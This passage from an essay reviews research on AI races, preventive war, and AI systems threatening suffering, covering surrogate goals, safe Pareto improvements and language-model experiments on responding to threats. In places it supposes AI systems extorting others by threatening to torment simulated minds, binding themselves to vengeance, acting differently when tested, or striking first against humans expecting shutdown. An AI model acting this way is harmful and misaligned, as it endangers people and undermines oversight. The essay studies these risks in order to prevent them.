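B might also hope to attack without starting a nuclear war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a rival could expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike on American AI projects to stay limited, because the United States would not want a nuclear war either. MAIM rests on a similar hope. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an attack costs B 0.05 in itself and has a one in ten chance of leading to a nuclear war that costs B 2, twice the value of the prize. The expected cost is 0.05 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.25. If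 the attack had the same even chance of success as the war in the example, and A's later cost were 0.05, B would still do better to attack. With a one in four chance of escalation, the expected cost would be 0.55, and B would do better to wait. B's decision could therefore depend on its guess about the chance of escalation, and no government has much experience to base that guess on.

### Would governments attack?

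Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting an AI race to lead to war. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan's status more dangerous, because many of the world's advanced chips come from there.

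However, superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. An attack also might not end the rival's programme. They doubt that China is racing for superintelligence now, and point out that the United States has loosened some of its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

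Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States must race because superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They do not try to predict what governments will believe, but if the argument is true and other governments understand it, an American project threatens their survival and gives them reason to attack it. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, but that would be very difficult because the project would need so much energy, equipment and staff. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

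This is a good argument against people who accept both assumptions, but it gives no reason to accept them. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that an attack can look tempting to players who know what the game is about. Real officials would have to judge from uncertain intelligence whether they were in such a race, and they would have to live with the consequences of an attack.

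A rival's doubts may help to keep the peace. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that a rival may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. In the example with costs of 0.1 each, suppose B believes there is a one in three chance that A's breakthrough will shift the odds by 0.45, and otherwise nothing will change. The expected shift is 0.15, less than the total cost of 0.2, so a bargain is possible again. The most dangerous time would be after the evidence became clear, if an attack could still stop the project. Before then, a government might not see enough reason to attack.

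### Could the rivals agree not to race?

Katzke and Futerman say that states deciding whether to race face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it gets 10 instead of 2. Advocates of racing often assume that states face a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

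With these payoffs, a state needs little trust to hold back. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better if q is above 1/9. But that result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about how good it would be to win, given the danger of losing control of the winning system or provoking a war on the way.

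Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to quantify this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose to race or to pause for safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or 0 if the winner takes everything. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states equally. The main unknown is how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe win.

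Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, if there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8, because coming second is then more acceptable, so a state has less reason to take the risk of racing.

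A government that really believed losing control meant extinction might put the harm far above 8.9 and stop racing on its own. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing surveys, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes. But a government can set up an institute and still behave as if it mainly feared coming second. The 15% figure is a judgment based on expert surveys. The model has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes that two unified states choose once and for all. Roussel and colleagues recognize that elections can make a government care more about the next few years than the long run.

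In this model a pause does not end the competition either, since one state still eventually wins, only more safely. Both models also leave out the possibility that a state attacks its rival. But two governments could agree that a race is foolish and still have a reason to fight if one was about to pull far ahead.

### When the parties are AI systems

AI systems might one day bargain with each other, for governments or for themselves, and they might avoid war better than people do. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers whether better ways to make commitments and disclose information would prevent conflict between such systems.

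Disclosure could deal with the problem of private information. An AI might let the other side inspect its code or test a copy of it to check that a threat is real or that its intentions are peaceful, which a government cannot do with its leader's mind. In the earlier example, if B could prove that its cost of war was only 0.1, it would get the offer of 0.4 and there would be no war. If B refused to show anything, the other side would have reason to suspect that it was bluffing.

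Better commitments could deal with shifting power. If A could build an AI that could not break a promise, and could prove this to B, then A could guarantee B a share of 0.45 after the breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but note that this could help with coercion as well as cooperation.

However, an AI that reveals its code to prove its honesty may also reveal how to defeat it, so it may prefer to risk war. Testing it from outside is safer but less reliable, since current AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the system that the inspector saw. The system's owner might have hidden another one, or might change the inspected system the next day. Patell and Guest add that an AI could keep its own promise and still help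 build a successor that did not keep it.

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause a fight if each side uses it to demand too much. Suppose two AIs each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of the prize, hoping the other will give way. If they do so at the same time, neither can back down, and they fight over a prize they could have split evenly. To avoid this, each would have to make its commitment depend on what the other had done.

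Openness will not prevent fighting if one side wants to fight. In his puzzle, Fearon assumes that war harms every side, except for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. An AI that valued harm to its opponent would be a similar exception, because it would count the opponent's loss as a gain.

Humans and AI systems could also face the preventive-war problem. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might fear that an AI was about to gain power over them, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. The AI would be the rising power in the inequality, and people could trust its promise to leave them alone only to the extent that it would still have reasons to keep that promise later.

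AI could make wars between humans more likely without having any goals of its own. Faster weapons leave less time to think, and a government that was falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Kenneth Payne, whose work on AI and strategy Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that an AI built to expect rational behaviour might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An AI might equally be calmer than a frightened official, but there is no safe way to test this in a real nuclear crisis.

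### Making a bargain hold

Inspections could help a lot if they caught a secret project early. In the example where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, B has reason to fight if it expects the odds to move from 0.5 to 0.95. If B could be sure of noticing the project and getting it stopped by the time the odds reached 0.6, the shift would be only 0.1 and B could wait.

Inspections also reveal things a state would rather keep secret. Katzke and Futerman draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and a country does not use that technology throughout its economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions before anyone has built it, because a project would need huge, visible data centres, which a state could keep apart from the computers its army uses. That may be too optimistic, because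 inspectors would also have trouble telling data centres apart, the same problem that weakens MAIM. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and inspectors could not watch all of it.

A could instead try to convince B that it will not abuse its strength. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could do this if it were about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Even gestures of goodwill that require sacrifice would not be enough, because an aggressive government would make them too. It would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. A promise is convincing only if the government would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it, and a state that no longer needs anyone's help may lose little from a bad reputation. Even a sincere government may lose an election,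 or change its mind when it sees how much it can do.

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over attacks and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A more speculative idea is to keep American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Suppose that in the example with costs of 0.1 each, A would lose chips worth 0.3 if it went to war after its breakthrough. Its later cost would rise to 0.4 and the total to 0.5, just above the shift of 0.45, so a bargain could hold. Patell and Guest admit that a loss that looks huge today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and that the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement now. The milder measures have a better chance of reassuring a rival that is worried but not convinced that it faces destruction, especially if the reassurance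 only has to last for the few years the rival needs to catch up.

Slower progress would help too. In Powell's version, where there is something new to divide in every period, a rising state may be unable to compensate its rival for a huge loss of power in one year. If the same shift took ten years, the rising state could compensate its rival for each year's loss out of that year's gains.

Governments can also try to prevent misunderstandings. The United States and China could, for example, keep a direct channel open for reporting AI incidents. A government whose AI had escaped and attacked computers abroad could then warn the victim before the victim retaliated. But a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway system, so the warning would be much more credible with evidence that the other side could check. The channel would help even less with the commitment problem,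 because a government that truthfully stated its intentions today would still be free to change them after a breakthrough.

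## Threats to cause suffering, and why some would be carried out

A war over AI could kill huge numbers of people without anyone wanting them to suffer, but Miller's conjecture requires that someone threaten to cause suffering to get their way and then carry out the threat. It is not obvious why anyone would carry it out, because by then the threat has already failed, and doing so usually leaves the threatener worse off.

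### Threats, warnings, trades and penalties

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that the speaker will harm the target unless the target gives something up, where the speaker would otherwise have no interest in doing the harm. In one example, Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and gains nothing from the harm to him.

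A warning is about harm that the speaker is not creating to gain leverage. For example, a government gives a warning when it tells its rival, "your AI may escape and damage both our countries." The sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) falls somewhere between a warning and a threat, because a government that sabotages a project gets much of what it demanded. Torturing people brings the threatener no such direct benefit, so a threat to do it is harder to believe.

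An offer to trade leaves the other side no worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Suppose an AI is running simulations in which minds suffer, and it asks for payment to stop. This is an offer to trade if the AI needs the simulations for its own research, but extortion if it started them to get paid. The two can look identical from outside, and Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade (*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*).

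Penalties under known rules have the same form as threats, since the enforcer would also rather not carry them out. A tax authority, for example, would rather not pay for prisons. But as Yudkowsky points out, taxpayers can count on being left alone if they follow the rule, whereas an extortionist who gets paid may come back and ask for more.

### Why suffering gives leverage

A threat has to endanger something the target cares about. A threatener can threaten a selfish person only through his own life and property, but can also threaten a mother through her child. If an agent cares about all sentient beings, a threatener can use any of them, including beings that do not exist yet and that the threatener would create only to hurt them.

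Suppose a target would lose 10 units by giving in, believes there is a 50% chance that the threat will be carried out if it refuses, and counts a year of torment for one mind as a loss of 0.001 units. Refusing then looks worse than giving in if more than 20,000 such years are threatened, because 0.5 × 20,000 × 0.001 = 10. A target that cared ten times as much about torment would give up as much as 100 units when threatened with 20,000 such years, and one that did not care about it would give up nothing.

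This could matter for AI systems that try to do what people want. Baumann imagines an AI that controls important resources and has learned human preferences. Another AI could try to get those resources by threatening to do whatever would most violate those preferences, such as killing people.

### How large is the danger?

The Center on Long-Term Risk writes that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI's help, "against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". The claim is in the preface to *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on how to keep advanced AI systems out of destructive conflicts.

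The preface notes that threats have endangered civilisation before, most obviously in the Cold War, and that AI may greatly increase the harm they can do. The superpowers threatened each other with nuclear destruction for decades and never carried it out. This shows that governments will make terrible threats, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would carry them out. The preface does not estimate how likely threats to cause suffering are, or how much suffering they would cause.

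A stronger argument works by elimination, since an AI is unlikely to hate people and an indifferent one has little reason to make them suffer. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, which covers AI safety research, made a similar argument in a comment below the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, concluding that conflict and carried-out threats are the most plausible way for an AI to cause suffering on purpose. But the reviewer also thought that an indifferent AI is the likelier danger and that most people should work on that. So threats might be the most likely cause of deliberate suffering and still be improbable. The argument also leaves out incidental suffering, which could add up to more in a very large civilisation.

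In a later post, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that some very smart people doubt that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely, and says it doesn't have space there for a thorough argument. Its current work also covers spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in AI systems, so it does not see threats as the only source of deliberate harm. The claim is a reasonable guess about what deserves study, but nobody has supported it with an estimate.

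### When threats pay

Suppose that a demand is worth 10 to the threatener, that carrying out the threat would cost it 2, and that the target yields with probability y. If the threatener punishes every refusal, the threat is worth on average

10y − 2(1 − y) = 12y − 2,

which is positive if y is above 1/6. If the target yields half the time, the threat is worth 4. It therefore pays to make the threat, and the threatener carries it out in the other half of cases. At y = 0.2 the threat is worth only 0.4 but still pays, and it ends in punishment four times out of five. How much the victims would suffer does not appear in the formula. An indifferent threatener takes their pain into account only if it makes the target more likely to yield.

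The sums hold only if the threatener always punishes a refusal, but once the target has refused, punishing it lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and gains nothing. A threatener considering only the present case would back down, and a target that knew this would never yield. The threat therefore works only if something other than the immediate payoff would make the threatener carry it out.

The threatener might punish a refusal to build a reputation for carrying out its threats. If it expects to face ten more targets, and punishing this one makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to yield, it can expect to gain 10 × 12 × 0.1, or 12 units, and it loses 2 by punishing. The threatener might also have bound itself in advance, for instance by building a system that punishes refusals automatically. It could then be unable to stop the punishment even if it no longer had anything to gain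 from it.

An AI might also carry out a threat because it likes punishing. The Center on Long-Term Risk reviews theories that some people came to value harming others because doing so helped their ancestors enforce norms, show that they would accept losses to win disputes, or get ahead of rivals. It suspects that some ways of training AI systems against one another could create similar pressures. An AI that wanted to hurt people whatever they did would not be making a threat, and yielding to it would not protect anyone.

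Now suppose the threatener knows that the target will never yield. The threat is then worth −2, so a threatener that only wants the prize has no reason to make it.

If the threatener cannot tell which targets are firm, firmness may protect nobody. Suppose 70% of targets never yield, 30% always do, and they all look alike. The chance that a given target yields, y, is then 0.3, so each threat is worth 1.6 on average to the threatener. It threatens everyone and punishes the 70% who refuse. Firm targets are safe only if they make up more than five sixths of all targets, or if they can prove that they are firm.

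A capable agent could also end up carrying out a threat if it commits to punishing refusal while its equally capable target commits to refusing. Their commitments would conflict, like those of the two AIs that each bind themselves to demand 60% of a prize. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that intelligence might not solve this problem, because even arbitrarily capable agents may start with different assumptions about each other, or reason differently when they have limited computing power, and so make incompatible demands.

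Experiments with simple learning systems point the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes work by Stastny and colleagues on agents trained separately with a learning algorithm called LOLA. The agents did well together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. They often did badly in a game where both players wanted to go to the same concert but each preferred a different one. These games involved no threats, so they are only indirect evidence about extortion, but they show that a system can learn to cooperate in one kind of situation and still fail when there are several acceptable agreements to choose from.

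### How the suffering could become vast

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an essay that urges people to warn leaders about suffering as well as extinction, points out that human cruelty is limited because torturers get tired, feel pity and eventually die. An AI might have none of these limits, and if minds can run on computers, it could copy its victims as easily as files. Suppose, for illustration, that one server can run one human-like mind at a hundred times normal speed. A data centre with a million servers could then produce 100 million years of torment in one year.

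Electricity and computers still cost money, so a threatener that cares only about the prize would limit how much harm it threatens. In the example where the target yields half the time, the threat stops being worthwhile once carrying it out costs 10, the value of the prize. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk would therefore require either extremely cheap computing or an enormous prize. AI systems dividing up the resources of a whole civilisation might have both.

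All this assumes that minds on computers can suffer, which philosophers dispute. A threat might work even if the assumption is false. A target that thought such minds had a one in ten chance of feeling pain might give their suffering a tenth of the usual weight, and the threatener could make up for this by threatening ten times as many. If the minds felt nothing, carrying out the threat wouldn't hurt them. Threats against living people don't depend on the assumption. But there are only about eight billion people, so an AI would have to keep them in pain for a very long time to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history by a wide margin.

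### Could an AI that cares about people make them less safe?

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* also describes an AI that protects humanity and a second AI that does not care about people but wants something from the first. The second AI could threaten to torture people, and might have to torture some of them first to prove that it was serious. The essay concludes that "aligning just one AI would be a net negative", where aligning an AI means giving it goals that match human values. If no AI cared about people, one AI could not pressure another by threatening them.

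The argument is right about the incentive, since this kind of blackmail is useless against an AI that everyone knows is indifferent to human pain. But the incentive disappears if the caring AI yields too rarely for threats to be worthwhile, which is less than one time in six in the example. The uncaring AI also needs victims. A strong enough protector might keep living people out of its reach, but could not easily stop it from creating minds on its own computers.

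People also care about their own pain, so an AI could coerce them directly, without involving another AI. In the essay's own example, Hernán Cortés used torture to break local resistance in Mexico, not to blackmail rival Spaniards. An AI could treat people the same way as long as it wanted their work or resources.

A caring AI also gives others a reason to treat people well, because it would be willing to offer something in return. Whether such an AI is "net negative" depends on what would happen if no AI cared about people. They might all die, or suffer as a by-product of something else, with nobody powerful on their side. The essay does not compare the two cases. Its argument gives a reason to prepare a caring AI for extortion before it meets hostile AIs, but does not show that people would be better off without it.

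### Refusing to yield

The simplest defence is never to give in to threats. This makes threats unprofitable, but only if threateners believe the agent will hold firm. An altruistic agent may find it especially hard to convince them, because it would have to stand by while others suffered, and the more it cares, the more tempted it will be to make an exception. It would also have to recognise threats reliably, because an agent that refused every offer that looked a little like extortion would lose many good bargains.

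Threateners lose out when a policy makes their targets immune, so Baumann warns that they may punish anyone who adopts one, to discourage others. They would aim this punishment at whatever the target originally cared about. He allows that a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable.

Without special instructions, language models have not responded to threats very sensibly. In preliminary trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write special instructions to make the models respond more variably to real threats and stop giving in to pointless ones.

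### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless if they are carried out, rather than to prevent them. Baumann, who credits Caspar Oesterheld with the idea, imagines that Alice wants to stay alive and fears death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

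In the example with a prize of 10, suppose that the threatener also loses 2 by making the sphere and that Alice yields to either threat half the time. The threatener then gets 4 on average either way, so it has no reason to resist the change or to go along with it. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which includes a remedy. The threatener can lose slightly less by carrying out the harmless threat than the harmful one. If it lost 1.9, it would get 4.05 on average and would prefer the change.

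Alice still loses whatever she hands over when she yields. The defence also depends on several conditions that may be hard to meet.

The threatener has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. But once she does care, she has a reason to hide it, since telling people invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests that she announce the change before making it. An AI system might find it easier to convince a threatener, because the threatener could inspect or simulate it. Developers could also give an AI a surrogate goal from the start.

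The threatener might also threaten both the sphere and Alice's life to increase the pressure. Baumann's answer is to make Alice care more about larger spheres, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can make a bigger one instead. But the expense of making platinum spheres and the difficulty of killing people may change over time and differ between threateners. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a main obstacle, because each side will usually know too little about how attractive the different threats are to the other.

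Surrogate goals may fail when several people care about the same victim. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, an extortionist who wants to pressure the whole family may go back to threatening Alice's life. Several AI systems that all cared about humanity would have the same problem unless they coordinated.

Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and objected that it would be unstable. An agent that truly hates platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats about them by adopting another surrogate goal or dropping the first. Baumann thinks the agent could prevent this by also caring about keeping its new goals. He is not sure how best to build in this concern, since the agent might later have good reasons to change those goals.

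### Tests on language models

In their main experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the company's own money. A model with a well-made surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

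Simply explaining the idea to the models and telling them to adopt the goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to yield. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) was slightly better still at making models respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones.

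The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where someone could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%. The change was about 9% for fine-tuned models and more than 10% for models that had only the explanation and answered without reasoning first. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the smallest side effects.

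These results are encouraging, but the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the best systems of 2026. The target could only give in or refuse. A surrogate goal can protect people only if the threatener believes in it and redirects its threats, and the experiment did not test whether this would happen.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. If both representatives demand it with armies behind them, a devastating war follows.

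The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it meant war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If both insist on the desert, the result is a deadlock instead of a war. Each country's instruction has to depend on the other's, and both have to be visible and binding, because otherwise one country could send its army after all. The representatives must also really treat the deadlock as a war, because if they secretly didn't mind it, they might both be more willing to insist on the desert.

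*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both drive on, each gets −9. If one drives on and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1 respectively. If both swerve, each gets 3. In the paper's version, one driver can also concede completely, which she would never do voluntarily. Conceding gives her 0 and the other driver 8.

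Before playing, the drivers make a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the papers determine what happens. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. In every other case, the second driver concedes and receives a payment from the first. A driver who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, but the one who swerves now gets 3, and if both swerve, each gets 4. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Each can see that the agreement cannot hurt without guessing what the other would have done.

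Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player, to see how often such agreements exist. Letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder, because the players could argue about who should pay whom. Random games may not resemble disputes between powerful AI systems, where the payments might be impossible to enforce.

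The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes another kind of improvement, in which the parties bargain as before but agree on a less destructive fallback if bargaining fails. Suppose two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, each will try to seize power but neither will use the device. In another version, the parties simulate a war and accept its result. The simulation would have to be simple enough that nobody inside it could suffer.

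A safer fallback may encourage larger demands. An AI that no longer fears the doomsday device might demand 90% instead of 80%, giving its rival a reason to reject the agreement. The rival could insist that the demand stay what it would have been without the agreement, but that is hard to check. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs, which renegotiate when they would otherwise clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper proves that under certain conditions each agent will want to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. One condition is that the agents can verify how each other's programs would have acted in different circumstances. Another concerns what they believe about rivals who refuse to take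 part.

None of this helps against an agent that wants its victims to suffer, because it would see a harmless substitute as a loss. DiGiovanni thinks agents that only want the prize will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, since everyone gains from them, but he worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, and its enemies would have to threaten what it really cared about.

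## Threats that rest on power not yet held

Unlike most people who make threats, the actors in Miller's conjecture cannot yet do the harm they threaten. They expect to be able to once they have won the race to superintelligence.

Suppose state A leads the race and expects a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals, within three years. It tells the leaders of state B to close their AI project now, and says that if they refuse, it will make them and their people suffer once it has won. A company could make the same threat to a competitor, or to officials who want to regulate it. But a state is in a better position to do so, because a government can arrest a company's directors long before the company wins.

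Making the threat is dangerous even for a state, because it gives B a reason to attack while it still can. In the earlier example of preventive war where each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, B would get 0.2 from war now and could count on up to 0.35 by waiting. If B won't close its project, and the threat leads it to expect an average loss of 0.2 from later punishment, waiting is worth at most 0.15 and B does better to attack.

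### The problem of punishing after victory

Once A has won, punishing B's leaders cannot change what they did during the race. An ordinary extortionist can hope that punishment will make this victim or the next one pay, but a state that can overpower everyone can take what it wants without threats. A government that cared only about the future would therefore have no reason to punish. B's leaders can work this out beforehand and ignore the threat.

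To ignore such a threat, however, its targets would have to be fairly sure that it would not be carried out. Suppose A threatens to punish B after winning unless B closes its project. B would lose 10 units by closing the project and 100 by being punished, and A has a 50% chance of winning. If B would be safe after giving in, it should give in when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A would punish it after winning. At 20%, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 units, the same as the loss from closing the project. So the threat can work even if A would probably not carry it out, and A needs only some plausible reason why it might.

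A winner might carry out its threats to keep a reputation for following through, but a decisive advantage removes most of that reputation's value. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that players expect fewer future dealings with each other as the stakes rise, because one of them may wipe out the rest. Reputation would still matter to a winner that could crush B but had to bargain with other nuclear powers. It might also matter to a government trying to keep a conquered population obedient, although superintelligent systems could probably watch and restrain people without punishing some to deter others. A winner that still needed a reputation would have less complete power, and probably fewer resources for causing suffering.

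### Building the punishment into an AI

Before it wins, A could also give its AI the goal of punishing B's leaders for refusing, so that the punishment might go ahead even if A's government later changed its mind.

Miller discussed a related idea years before his post on violence. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an artificial general intelligence might change its own goals so that it could threaten, promise and resist blackmail more effectively. For the new goals to influence other agents, those agents would have to be able to observe them at least partly. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly suggests in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that people can rarely commit themselves to lifelong vengeance at will, but an AI might do so by altering its code.

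Convincing the target is harder. According to the essay on commitment and credibility, checking what an AI will do may take a lot of work by both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. The essay therefore concludes that AI systems will probably find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. It makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are too crude for a complicated trade agreement but good enough for a destructive threat.

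However, a punishment that depends on winning a race years from now is complicated. A's engineers will change the AI many times before then, and B would have to believe the goal would survive every change. A's leaders would also have to give up the power to cancel the punishment, even if it started by mistake. Automatic nuclear retaliation carries the same risk, and according to the essay, unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches.

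Better technology for making commitments might do harm before it helps. Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments could lead actors to make threats more often, so that conflict does more damage overall. Suppose that when commitments are weak, two of ten states make threats and half their targets refuse, so one threat is carried out. If stronger commitments lead eight states to make threats and only a quarter of their targets refuse, two threats are carried out, even though each threat is more likely to work.

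### Revenge

A wish for revenge could survive victory because it does not depend on gaining anything. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, use revenge to explain why nuclear threats are credible. Other governments expect a country in ruins to fire back even though it would gain nothing by doing so. McDermott and colleagues argue that people expect to enjoy striking back, and that this pleasure overrides their judgment of costs and benefits. In their view, the desire for revenge evolved partly because it deters attackers, though someone seeking revenge need not be thinking about deterrence.

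Their theory also suggests when a victorious A would want revenge. They think a threat of massive retaliation may lack credibility if crossing the red line does the threatener no real harm, citing President Obama's warning about chemical weapons in Syria. By contrast, a state may station a few advisers in an allied country because their deaths would create the anger needed for a war. B's refusal to close a research project would hurt nobody in A, but an attack on A's data centres could kill engineers there. Violence during the race could therefore make later punishment more likely and the threat of it more credible. This links force to vast suffering more directly than Miller's half-sentence does.

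But the theory is mainly about why people strike back after an attack, and a government that has won may have years to calm down. The United States helped to rebuild Japan after a war that had caused intense hatred on both sides. Revenge on the people responsible for an attack would also have far too few victims to be an s-risk.

Even if an AI had no desire for revenge, it could carry out revenge for the people who controlled it. Clifton and colleagues consider an "unforgiving" AI, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it disliked, but they think such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder spite is easier to imagine, and would make an AI more willing to fight because the harm to its opponent would offset some of its own losses.

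### When punishment and mercy are both cheap

A winner with vast resources could punish its old opponents while giving up almost nothing. It would still need a reason to do so, but a very weak one may be enough. Suppose that A's leaders value revenge at 0.5 units. They will punish if it means giving up 0.001 units, but not if it means giving up 2.

Mercy would take just as few resources. Leaders who felt slightly more pity than resentment would spare their opponents and could also make them rich. If A expected its economy to grow to a million times the size of today's world economy, it could offer B a millionth of it in return for closing B's project. That share would equal everything the world now produces.

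A promise of payment has some of the same problems as a threat, since A would no longer need to pay after winning. But B would gladly help check that the promise was genuine, and the offer would give B no reason to attack. A would therefore usually do better to offer payment than to make a threat, if its leaders were willing to reward a rival. They might also promise B wealth if it gave in and threaten it with suffering if it did not.

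A threat also has to come with a believable promise of safety for those who obey. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that it often fails because the targets expect punishment even if they comply. He illustrates this with attempts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Making a threat more credible can make the promise of safety less believable, because a state that has built the means to punish B, and shown that it is willing to use them, may look likely to punish B whatever B does.

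This problem would be especially bad for A, because nobody could hold it to its promise after it had won. Giving in would also make A's victory more likely. Suppose that A has a 50% chance of winning if B refuses and an 80% chance if B closes its project, and that a victorious A would have a 40% chance of punishing B if B had refused and a 25% chance if it had complied. B's overall chance of being punished is then 20% whether it refuses (0.5 × 0.4) or complies (0.8 × 0.25), so giving up its project would make it no safer.

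### Commitment races

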